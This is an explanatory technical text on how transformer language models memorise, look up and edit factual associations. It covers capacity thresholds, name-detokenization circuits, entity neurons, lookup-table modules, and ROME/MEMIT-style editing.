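Facts also share a model with everything else it learns from its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies, like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, with ordinary web text. They trained Pythia models on the mixture and counted a fact as memorized if the model completed it exactly.

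A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies mixed with other text, had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up no more than a quarter of the training text. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only once their share passed 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text to about 80% when they made up 40%. Accuracy jumped in the same way when Gu and colleagues kept the mixture fixed and increased the model's size.

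The small model had enough capacity for the facts. At about 50 bits each, 320,000 biographies contain 16 million bits, while 70 million parameters can store about 140 million at the usual rate of about 2 bits per parameter. More training didn't help much. When biographies made up 20% of the text, each one appeared about 3,000 times during training, and the model still learned almost none of them.

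Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing how much the loss falls when the model uses capacity for biographies and when it uses it for web text. Each bit stored about a biography reduces the loss in proportion to how often that biography occurs, and this benefit stays the same until the model has stored all the biographies. The benefit of learning more about web text shrinks as the model improves. A small model should therefore use all its capacity for web text. Once the model is large enough for the two benefits to be equal, additional capacity should go to biographies until the model has stored them all.

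The jump is abrupt because every biography is equally frequent. If frequencies vary, each fact has its own threshold, and the model should learn facts gradually, starting with the most common. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies in 100 groups of decreasing frequency. The lowest frequency at which a model reached 80% accuracy scaled as its parameter count to the power −1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts 14 times rarer. Gu and colleagues had predicted an exponent of −1.28 from how quickly the loss on web text falls with model size.

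Tests on real facts used monthly Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of frequency. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models reliably answered questions about less popular subjects, although the slope of this relationship differed between families. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also relates factual recall to model size and topic frequency.

The agreement between the exponents supports the capacity explanation, but learning speed could produce a similar pattern. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that larger models memorize faster even when the data have no statistical structure. A larger model could therefore learn rarer facts before training ends, whether or not web text competes for its capacity. In Allen-Zhu and Li's junk-data experiments, other text delayed the learning of useful facts without filling the model's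 memory. Gu and colleagues' calculation describes a fully trained model, so it doesn't address how long training takes. In their experiments, the number of training steps needed to reach 40% accuracy grew faster than exponentially as the biographies' share of the data fell, so it is hard to tell facts a model will never learn from facts it learns extremely slowly.

### Learning more facts from fewer

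If facts below a threshold frequency are lost, removing some of them from the training data can save the rest. The remaining facts then take up the freed space and occur more often. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model and the 1.28 million biographies, keeping a random subset and leaving the biographies' total share of the text unchanged:

| Biographies kept in training | Accuracy on all the biographies |
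|---|---|
| 100% | near zero |
| 62.5% | near zero |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

The best subset is the largest one that still keeps each biography above the threshold. Keeping slightly more people loses nearly everything, and keeping far fewer leaves capacity unused.

Shortening the text works similarly, because each fact then takes fewer tokens and can occur more often. Gu and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people. They added compressed entries that listed only a name, birth date and occupation, and kept the biographies' share of the training text at 10%. When these entries totaled 30% of the original biographies' length, the model learned about 20 times as many facts.

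In *Cram Less to Fit More* (2026), Jiayuan Ye, Vitaly Feldman and Kunal Talwar also found that models memorize more facts when the training data is pruned. Xu, Guo and colleagues cite the paper in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) as evidence that pruning makes better use of limited capacity. Random pruning is useful when all facts are equally frequent and equally valuable. When frequencies vary, the calculation at the start of this section supports removing the rarest facts first, because they account for the fewest queries.

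## How does a transformer look up a name that is split over several tokens?

The capacity results for MLP layers assume that each fact already has a single key vector. In real text, the key is often a name made of several tokens, and no single token identifies the person. For example, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but someone named Michael Duncan may not have.

Suppose attention adds the vectors for the first name and the surname. No linear readout of the sum can pick out just Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, because their scores must add up to the same total as those of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The same problem arose with Alice's and Bob's birthplaces and workplaces. Some nonlinear step therefore has to respond to the combination of tokens.

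### From a name to a sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind looked for that step in a trained model. They prompted Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, with an example about golf followed by a sentence such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

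By switching off parts of the model, they reduced the computation to three stages:

1. Attention in the first two layers copies the first name to the position of the surname. For two-token names, the result is close to a plain sum of two vectors, one for each token.
2. MLP layers 2 to 6 (counting from 0) turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
3. Later attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the sentence.

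Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from that head's weights left accuracy at 98%. Reading the sport after layer 6 gave about 90% accuracy. Accuracy was still 85% when the team also removed the rest of the prompt and all attention from layer 2 onwards. Most of the lookup therefore happens in five MLP layers that receive little more than the name. Including more MLP layers raised accuracy to as much as 94%, so layer 6 is not a sharp boundary.

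### Do single neurons recognise the name?

One neuron can detect a pair of tokens. Suppose it adds 1 for Michael and 1 for Jordan, subtracts 1, and sets any negative result to zero. Its output is then 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan.

The first hypothesis is that each neuron responds to many athletes, since a separate neuron for each one would be wasteful. A neuron that detects Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan also responds to Tim Jordan. But each athlete activates a different set of neurons, so their contributions to the correct sport add up while errors like this mostly cancel. The Google DeepMind team called this single-step detokenization and tested three of its predictions.

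If every neuron reads the tokens directly, the MLP layers don't need one another's output. The team replaced the signal from one MLP layer to another with its average, and performance dropped significantly, especially for signals from layer 2. On its own, this is weak evidence against direct reading, because layer 2 might only rescale the name vectors in a way that later layers rely on.

The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall and measured how much each neuron in the five layers affected each fact. The neurons' effects on one fact correlated very weakly with their effects on another, except between the years of his NBA draft and an Olympics.

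Finally, the neurons that pass the sport on to the layer-16 head should detect the combination of tokens themselves. To test this, the team calculated for each neuron's activation a

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(other Jordans) − a(other Michaels) + a(neither name)

The excess is 0 if the neuron only adds the two tokens' contributions, and 1 for the detector described above. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the excess that reached the layer-16 head arose in the neurons that feed it directly, so most of the combining must happen earlier. The team cautions that it made many subjective choices in this measurement, but together the three results make the single-step account very unlikely for this model.

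### Hashing before lookup

A hash function scrambles its input so that even similar inputs get unrelated outputs. The second hypothesis is that the first few MLP layers scramble names in a similar way, and that later layers look up the result.

A nonlinear layer can look up a split name by reducing its overlap with other names. Suppose all name tokens have perpendicular vectors of equal length. Two people who share a first name then have keys with a cosine similarity of 0.5. A layer that squares overlaps, like the gated construction by Garcia and colleagues, lowers this to 0.25, and one that cubes them lowers it to 0.125. Once the names are nearly perpendicular, a neuron whose input weights are the sum of all the baseball players' vectors will respond to them and to hardly anyone else. The lookup stage is then an ordinary associative memory with well-separated keys.

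Hashing doesn't require any facts, so random weights could do it. The strict form of the hypothesis predicts that the hashing layers process known and unknown names alike, and that an athlete's sport can't be read from the layers' output. Both predictions were wrong. The MLP outputs were larger for known names. Linear classifiers trained on 80% of the athletes and tested on the rest were already about 50% accurate on the summed tokens, compared with 33% for guessing, probably because some athletes have distinctive names. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a marked increase between layers 4 and 5.

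Another experiment measured how thoroughly the layers separate similar names. The team compared the average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with the average for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. A linear layer gives the same average for both pairs, which scores 0%. A layer scores 100% if the swapped names are as far from the originals as unrelated names are.

| Layer | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained MLP layers | mostly 60–70% |
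| The same layers with shuffled weights | 20–40% |
| Calculated for a wide layer of random ReLU neurons | 38% |
| Calculated for a layer that squares overlaps | 71% |

The two calculated rows assume perpendicular name vectors of equal length. Training evidently made the layers separate similar names better than random weights would. The scores were about the same when all the names were unknown, as hashing predicts. But every MLP breaks up linear structure to some extent, so the test can't show that the early layers do nothing else.

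The clearest sign of lookup was a neuron in layer 5 that responds to baseball players. In pairs of one baseball player and one other athlete, its activation was higher for the baseball player 89% of the time. Fixing the activation at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal from earlier layers, but when the team removed that part of its input, its activation was still higher for the baseball player 83% of the time. It also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links", so it isn't purely a baseball neuron.

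The team's best guess is that early layers mostly hash the name but also contain some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. This fits all the results, but the team found it extremely hard to test. In one attempt, they removed from each athlete's vector everything that a combination of the other athletes' vectors could reproduce. The baseball neuron still separated the players 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This could mean that the neuron used information specific to each athlete, but the team realised that noise in the vectors could also have let some of the shared baseball signal survive the removal.

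They think they mostly failed at their larger goal of explaining how the weights produce the right sport. The dataset was small for that purpose, with 1,500 facts for about 50,000 neurons. There may also be little to find, because the intermediate steps in looking up an arbitrary fact need not have a meaning of their own.

### Neurons for famous names

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, report that some names have a neuron of their own. They searched Qwen2.5-7B for these neurons, which they call entity cells. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and ranked all the MLP neurons by how strongly and consistently each responded at the end of the name. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

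They then multiplied the neuron's activation by negative numbers. At −3, the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama fell to 12% of its normal level, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at nearly 100%. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. Multiplying by −3 removes a neuron's contribution and also adds three times its opposite, so the result shows that the neuron can block access to the facts, but not that the model cannot recall them without it.

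In the reverse experiment, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average vector of many entities. When they switched on the missing entity's neuron, the model's top five next tokens included a correct answer for 63% of the questions it could answer with the name present. The figure was 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron or none. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, from settings up to 200 times the activation's normal deviation from the average, and acknowledge that this may make the results look better than a fixed strength would.

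The neuron for Obama usually responded to misspellings of his name, and the neuron for Paris usually responded to "Paris" in other languages, so neither is tied to one sequence of tokens. But Troy shares a neuron with Helen of Troy, Madrid with Atlético de Madrid, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, which suggests that some of these neurons mainly detect the last word.

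Names of several words also did worse on the suppression test. Of the people on the list, 11 of the 16 with one-word names passed, but only 15 of the other 32 did. Those 15 include Michael Jackson and Will Smith, whose surnames alone would not identify them.

Results varied widely between models. The second test in this table allowed up to five neurons per entity:

| Model | Entities passing the suppression test, out of 200 | Of those, answers restored by activating neurons |
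|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base version for 190 of the 200 entities. The evidence from Qwen3-8B, a later model in the family, was weaker.

Both findings can be true, because they concern different models and mostly different kinds of names. Yona and colleagues chose very famous entities, which may each justify a dedicated neuron. At the usual rate of 2 bits per parameter, the weights of one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B could store about 450 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, so names of minor athletes probably have to share neurons.

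Fame can't be the whole explanation, because Michael Jordan is very famous, yet the neurons that mattered for one fact about him in Pythia mostly didn't matter for the others. The two accounts may also be compatible, since an entity cell in layer 3 could be the lookup stage for names that earlier layers have already separated. Yona and colleagues didn't test whether their neurons combine the tokens themselves.

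Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found individual neurons informative. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. With all other neurons fixed at their average values, about 200 were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost completely. They also found small sets of neurons that handle the step from a city to its state. These results don't show how many other facts the same neurons help store.

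### Writing the weights by hand

Another way to test an explanation of lookup is to build a network from it. In July 2026, two researchers challenged others to construct weights without gradient descent that store as many two-token facts as a trained network. Each fact assigns a random label to a pair of input tokens, so there is no pattern to learn.

They first trained many versions of a one-layer transformer to see which parts mattered. Adding an MLP raised the number of facts by between 60% and 373%. Replacing attention with a plain sum of two token vectors worked at least as well, probably because it is easier to train. The challenge therefore uses only an MLP. Every token adds a number to each ReLU neuron's input, and a matrix turns the neurons' outputs into label scores.

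Their own solution works as follows:

1. Assign several neurons to each label, so that labels share neurons but any two have few in common.
2. For each neuron, choose token weights of −1, 0 or 1 so that it is inactive on every fact whose label uses it and active on as many others as possible.
3. Give each neuron a negative output weight for its own labels and zero for all others.

The correct label then scores exactly zero. A wrong label scores below zero unless all its neurons are also inactive. If each neuron has an independent 50% chance of being inactive and a label has ten neurons, the chance that a wrong label also scores zero is about 1 in 1,000. Willshaw's Associative Net uses the reverse test, in which a value line fires only if all its switches are on. Inactive neurons are convenient because ReLU sets them all to exactly zero, while active ones vary in strength.

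When 90% accuracy was enough, the number of facts the hand-coded networks stored grew as the model's dimension to the power 1.93, compared with 1.97 for trained networks. But the hand-coded networks stored 9.7 times fewer facts. When every fact had to be correct, the gap reached a factor of about 27 and widened as the models grew. Training the output matrix while keeping the hand-coded token weights reduced the gap to a factor of about 3.5 at both accuracy levels, and the growth rates then matched. Much of the gap therefore comes from the simple output weights.

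A hand-coded network that matched the trained ones might still work differently. Trained networks seem to identify labels by which neurons are active, not by which are inactive. Adapting the construction by Dugan and colleagues gave better preliminary results, but the two researchers doubt that gradient descent would find it.

They also describe a very efficient design that uses one more neuron than there are input tokens. The first token switches off all but one of the ordinary neurons, and the second token sets the remaining neuron to a number that stands for the label. The extra neuron, which is always on, helps convert that number into scores. With 1,000 tokens, this network stores a label for each of the million possible pairs. Language models have far fewer neurons per layer than there are names, so they can't use this method for every name.

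### Giving the model a table

A designer can also avoid the problem by adding a real lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, describes a module called Engram that does this. At each position, a conventional hash function converts the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers in large tables. "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Duncan" therefore lead to unrelated rows from the start.

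There are too many possible sequences for each to have its own row, so different sequences sometimes collide. Engram uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, because two sequences that collide under one will rarely collide under the others. It also multiplies what it retrieves by a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the model's current state, k is a vector computed from the retrieved rows, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the retrieved information doesn't fit the context, the gate is close to zero. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opens at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great".

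For a fixed total size, the best results came from moving 20–25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token from expert MLPs to the tables. With 26.7 billion total parameters, the model with tables scored 55.9% on a set of reasoning tasks, and the model without them scored 50.9%. On PopQA, which includes many little-known entities, they scored 19.4% and 19.2% respectively. The tables therefore hardly increased the number of rare facts the model could recall at a given size, as expected if storage depends mainly on the parameter count.

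Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvement in reasoning to the tables freeing layers for other work. They cite an ordinary model that needed six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, its internal state represented only the country Wales, and by the fifth it represented the title "Princess of Wales". With Engram, the state after layer 5 resembled the state after about layer 12 of the model without it.

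When the tables were switched off after training, the model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The paper concludes that the tables are the main store of factual knowledge. However, the same drop would occur if the tables only identified the name and later layers supplied the facts, so the experiment doesn't show where the facts are stored.

Several other models now use learned lookups of this kind. *NGM* (2026) lists some of them and proposes a version that needs no training, because it builds vectors for token sequences from the model's existing embeddings. In *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues examined DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model whose lookup tables take up 40% of its stored size. Setting the tables to zero lowered the model's PopQA score from 52.4% to about 15.6%.

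The tables matter most for rare names. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Compressing the tables to about one bit per number lowered the score by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA's entities and by 1.5 points on the most popular quarter. At about two bits per number, the overall score fell by 0.9 points.

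## What does editing single facts reveal about how MLPs store them?

Another way to study a memory is to change one entry and see what happens to the others. If the second matrix of an MLP is a linear associative memory, a short calculation gives the weight change that replaces one fact while disturbing the rest as little as possible. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an editing method based on this idea, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

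ROME's choice of where to edit comes from a procedure called causal tracing, which gives GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "Space Needle". Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The procedure then restores some of the model's internal vectors from the undisturbed run. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name raised the probability to 15.0%. Restoring attention outputs at that token added only 1.6 percentage points. ROME therefore edits an MLP in the middle layers, using its activity at the last token of the name.

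### The smallest change that stores a new fact

ROME changes only W, the second matrix of one MLP. The input to W is the vector of m hidden activations, so here that vector is the key. In GPT-2 XL, d is 1,600 and m is 6,400. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method takes three steps:

1. Average the hidden activity at the end of "Space Needle" over 50 short random lead-in texts. This gives the key k.
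2. Use gradient descent to find an output vector v that makes the model answer "Paris", while changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. Calculate a new matrix that returns v for k.

For the third step, let the columns of K and V be the keys and values that the layer already holds. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the matrix with the smallest total squared error on these pairs. The new matrix must also minimise that error, but subject to the condition W_new k = v. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one equation for each matrix:

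WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

W_new KKᵀ = VKᵀ + akᵀ

The vector a is a Lagrange multiplier, an unknown that enforces the new condition. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. With C = KKᵀ, and a chosen so that the condition holds, the result is

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first factor, v − Wk, is the difference between the output the edit requires and the layer's current output. The second, C⁻¹k, determines which inputs trigger this change. Dividing by kᵀC⁻¹k scales the edit so that k triggers the full change. The formula doesn't contain V, so the edit can be computed without knowing which facts the layer stores. Meng and colleagues estimated C from the layer's activity on Wikipedia text.

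For any other key q, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (qᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is the same crosstalk as in an outer-product memory, except that C⁻¹ weights the overlap between keys. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that C⁻¹ suppresses directions that are common among existing keys and amplifies those that are rare.

Suppose the old keys have a total squared length of 9 along the first of two directions and 1 along the second, and the new key is (1, 1). Without C⁻¹, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each trigger half the change. With C⁻¹, (1, 0) triggers 10% of it and (0, 1) triggers 90%, which reduces the total squared disturbance to the old keys' outputs from 2.5 to 0.9 times the squared length of the change.

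In a real layer, one edit disturbs other outputs only slightly. If k is a typical key, the average squared change for other keys is about 1/m of the squared change for k. In GPT-2 XL, unrelated outputs therefore shift by about 1/80 as much as the edited output.

### How well single edits worked

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues wrote CounterFact, a benchmark in which an editing method must insert false statements. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The last column covers similar subjects that share the old answer and should keep it.

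| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt succeeds | Rephrased prompt succeeds | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the first of the tested methods to do well on all three measures. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy.

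The criterion for a successful edit is lenient, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. On average, the new answer was more probable by 98 percentage points for the edited prompt, but by only 63 for rephrased prompts. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it names as Seattle's landmark, as one would expect if the subject serves as the key.

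### Thousands of edits at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to large batches and called the result MEMIT. It no longer requires the new outputs to be exact, and minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are the required changes to their outputs, the solution is

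W_new = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The term K₁K₁ᵀ corrects for overlaps among the new keys, much as the pseudo-inverse rule does. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. Since C adds up one term per stored key, multiplying by 15,000 amounts to assuming the layer already holds about 15,000 typical associations. A larger multiplier protects the old outputs better but writes the new facts less completely.

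MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it uses six layers. The first layer supplies a sixth of the required change, the next supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest.

The following results are for 10,000 facts from a question-answering dataset, inserted into GPT-J. ROME made its edits one after another.

| Method | Correct on edited facts | Correct on rephrased questions | Correct on unrelated facts |
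|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

The last column is a weak test of side effects because it uses randomly chosen facts, and the ROME paper warns that damage is most likely for subjects similar to the edited one. MEMIT remains a common reference method, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) studies it as the representative of its class.

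Spreading edits across layers matters mainly for large batches. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, restricted both methods to one layer and found that they scored almost the same on single edits. With MEMIT, one layer could take batches of up to 1,024 edits in GPT-2 XL, 4,096 in GPT-J and only 256 in Llama 2 7B.

These numbers are weak evidence of how many facts the layers can store, because an edit specifies a whole output vector, which is the strictest of the retrieval criteria. A matrix with 6,400 inputs can exactly satisfy at most 6,400 independent constraints of this kind, although its 10 million weights could hold hundreds of thousands of random facts under top-1 retrieval. Gupta and colleagues also derived a batch version of ROME with exact constraints and used it for up to 10,000 edits. To keep the calculation stable, they had to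 add a small constant to the diagonal of one matrix, which makes the edits approximate again.

### Does a working edit show that the layer is a linear memory?

ROME's success is weaker evidence about how MLPs store facts than it first appears, because its formula works for almost any matrix. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that any linear map can count as an associative memory, and applies ROME to Mamba, a language model without attention or separate MLP layers.

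The derivation works without assuming that training produced a least-squares memory. Gupta and colleagues require only that the new matrix give nearly the same outputs as W for the old keys, and they get the same formula. The formula holds whether those outputs encode facts, grammar or nothing in particular. Gradient descent has also already chosen v to produce the new answer, so once the layer outputs v, the model is almost certain to succeed on the edited prompt.

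Success on rephrased prompts and similar subjects is more informative because it shows that the hidden activity at the end of a name identifies the subject, and that later layers can read a property of the subject from what the MLP adds there. The layer can therefore hold a fact as a key-value pair, but this doesn't show that it held the original fact that way.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where the original fact seems to be stored. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured at several layers how much of the correct answer's probability causal tracing restored and how much a ROME edit raised the probability of a new answer. If editing overwrites a stored fact, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6, the usual place for editing this model, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was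 close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

The large effect of layer choice probably reflects mainly ROME's failure at the last layer, since it scored above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested. Scores that high also leave little variation for tracing to explain. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues found the same lack of relationship between tracing and editing success with rephrased prompts and similar subjects, on a second dataset and in GPT-2 XL. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where the original location ought to matter more. Across all the variants and editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what layer choice explained.

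Hase and colleagues' proposed explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Each MLP adds its output to the same running vector, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. This fits a conjecture in the ROME paper that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. If the explanation is right, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact but doesn't confirm that training put it there. Hase and colleagues caution that they tested only short English prompts, and no model larger than GPT-J.

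### How similar are the keys of real facts?

A linear memory works best if its keys are nearly perpendicular. *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?* (Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli, 2025) measured the angles between the keys, which are the inputs to the second MLP matrix, in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B. The keys were relatively close to perpendicular for randomly selected tokens, but much less so for the subject tokens that models use to recall facts. The paper concludes that the linear-memory account suits generic retrieval, and that editing facts risks side effects on related ones.

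A linear memory can have similar keys, though they increase its crosstalk. ROME measures the overlap between keys through C⁻¹, which discounts anything that most keys have in common, so the raw angle doesn't quite determine an edit's side effects. Two subject vectors could form a small angle because they share one large component that most keys also have, and editing one might still barely affect the other. The angle measurements would predict side effects more directly if they included this correction.

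C⁻¹ can't separate keys that are similar in ways only a few related facts share. In a small transformer trained on invented facts, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) found that facts with the same answer had similar keys and values. This arrangement may help a network store related facts together, but changing one of them will then affect the others.

### What goes wrong when edits accumulate

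The small disturbances from single edits add up. In an MLP with m hidden neurons, E edits that push in unrelated directions move a typical output by about √(E/m) times the length of one edit. GPT-J has 16,384 hidden neurons per MLP, so 10,000 edits to one layer would shift unrelated outputs by about 0.8 times the length of an edit. Similar keys would make the shift larger. Sequential ROME also keeps using the C calculated before the first edit, so it doesn't specifically protect earlier edits from later ones.

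ROME collapses at 10,000 edits because of how the edits overlap, not because GPT-J runs out of room. MEMIT put the same number of facts into the same model. At about 20 bits each, 10,000 facts contain 200,000 bits, while the second matrix of a single MLP has 67 million weights.

In 2024, Akshat Gupta and two colleagues described two phases of decline under sequential editing. The model first gradually forgets earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks, then abruptly loses nearly everything. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced sudden collapses to an error in the original code, which used the averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key from a single prompt in others. The formula divides by kᵀC⁻¹k, which is always positive when the same key is used throughout. When the keys differ, the divisor can come close to zero, which makes the edit enormous. Correcting the code avoids the sudden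 collapse but can't eliminate the gradual loss, which is what crosstalk would produce.

Chenhui Hu and colleagues analysed that loss in *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024). They extended the editing formula from one edit to a long series and found an interference term that disappears only if the representations of different facts don't overlap. They found overlap in every language model they examined.

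Null-space editing tries to store new facts in directions that the old keys don't use. If a matrix P removes every direction the old keys use, replacing an update Δ with ΔP leaves all the old outputs unchanged. AlphaEdit, by Junfeng Fang and colleagues, is the best-known method of this kind. *CaseEdit* (2025) applied null-space editing to commonsense knowledge in small language models.

Strictly speaking, a heavily used layer has no such free directions. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* points out, 6,400 independent keys fill all the dimensions in GPT-2 XL, and editors normally protect many more keys than that. Null-space methods therefore have to treat directions with very little activity as empty, which makes them a stricter form of what C⁻¹ does in ROME. The edit can then respond only to the part of its subject's key that lies in those directions. If that part is small, the weight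 change has to be large, which also magnifies noise in the key.

### Replacing the whole MLP

The MLP swaps described earlier can also edit facts. When Dugan and colleagues swapped the MLP of a one-layer transformer, the model's loss on tokens unrelated to the facts rose by only about 3%. When they changed 10% of the facts, swapping scored twice as high as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on a measure of editing success. Garcia and colleagues report nearly perfect scores for swapping in their own version of the test, which scores both correct edits and the absence of side effects. The earlier editors fell as low as about 30% when 10% of the facts changed.

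Whoever builds the replacement MLP has the complete list of old and new facts and can rearrange them all. ROME and MEMIT, by contrast, use only the new facts and a summary of the old keys.

The small models also hold far more facts for their size than the large ones in the MEMIT experiment. The MLP described earlier stored 16,384 book-author pairs with 512 hidden neurons, so changing 10% of its facts means about 1,640 edits. That is more than three times the number of output vectors its last matrix can set exactly. If the keys are random, they also fill all directions about equally, so a null-space method has no little-used directions in which to make its changes. In GPT-J, 10,000 edits were fewer than the hidden neurons of a single layer, and MEMIT spread them over six layers. The score of 30% is therefore plausible for a nearly full memory, but it doesn't predict how the same editors perform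 on a few thousand facts in a large model.

A pretrained language model also lacks the conditions that make swapping work. In the small transformers, one MLP stores all the facts and does little else, and the researchers adapted the surrounding architecture to keep it that way. In a model like Pythia 2.8B, several MLP layers share the lookup and also do other work. To replace such a layer, researchers would need a list of everything it does, which they don't have.

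## How does capacity for looking facts up differ from capacity for computing with them?

For a given number of parameters, the limit on how many new features a network can compute from old ones is nearly the same as the limit on how many facts it can store. The two capacities differ on questions with several steps, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" If a network finds Bob's mother only in its last layer, it has no layers left to look up her boss, even if it stores that fact.

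Both tasks need far more width than merely representing features as directions. The table gives approximate widths for a single layer:

| Task | Width for one million items | Width for one billion items |
|---|---|---|
| Represent features, at most two active at once | 500 | 750 |
| Store one-to-one facts in one matrix | 5,300 | 204,000 |
| Compute new features from pairs of old ones | at least 3,700 | at least 144,000 |

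The widths for representation come from the guarantee for almost orthogonal vectors, with overlaps of up to 1/3 allowed because two active features still stand out from an inactive one. The widths for storage come from the top-1 formula, d² = 2N log N. The widths for computation come from a lower bound in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024), with its unknown constant set to 1. Increasing the number of items a thousandfold adds about 250 dimensions to the width for representation but multiplies the other two widths by almost 40.

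### Combining features that share neurons

The simplest computing task is to take the AND of two yes-or-no features, which is on only if both features are on. A single ReLU neuron can do this, as in the "Michael Jordan" detector described earlier. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and this method needs one neuron per pair.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how neurons can share the work if only a few features are active at once:

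1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1, and subtract 1 from its input. The neuron is then active only if at least two of its features are on.
2. To read off the AND of a pair, average the outputs of all neurons connected to both features.

If both features are on, every neuron in this average outputs at least 1. If only one is on, a neuron in the average outputs 0 unless it also connects to another active feature, which is rare. For K features and a permitted error of ε, the number of neurons needed grows as 1/ε² times a power of log K. If the input features are in superposition, the number grows as √K/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

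These results describe growth rates and are not very informative at ordinary sizes. For 1,000 features, the (log K)⁸ in the proof is about five million, so using one neuron per pair would take fewer neurons.

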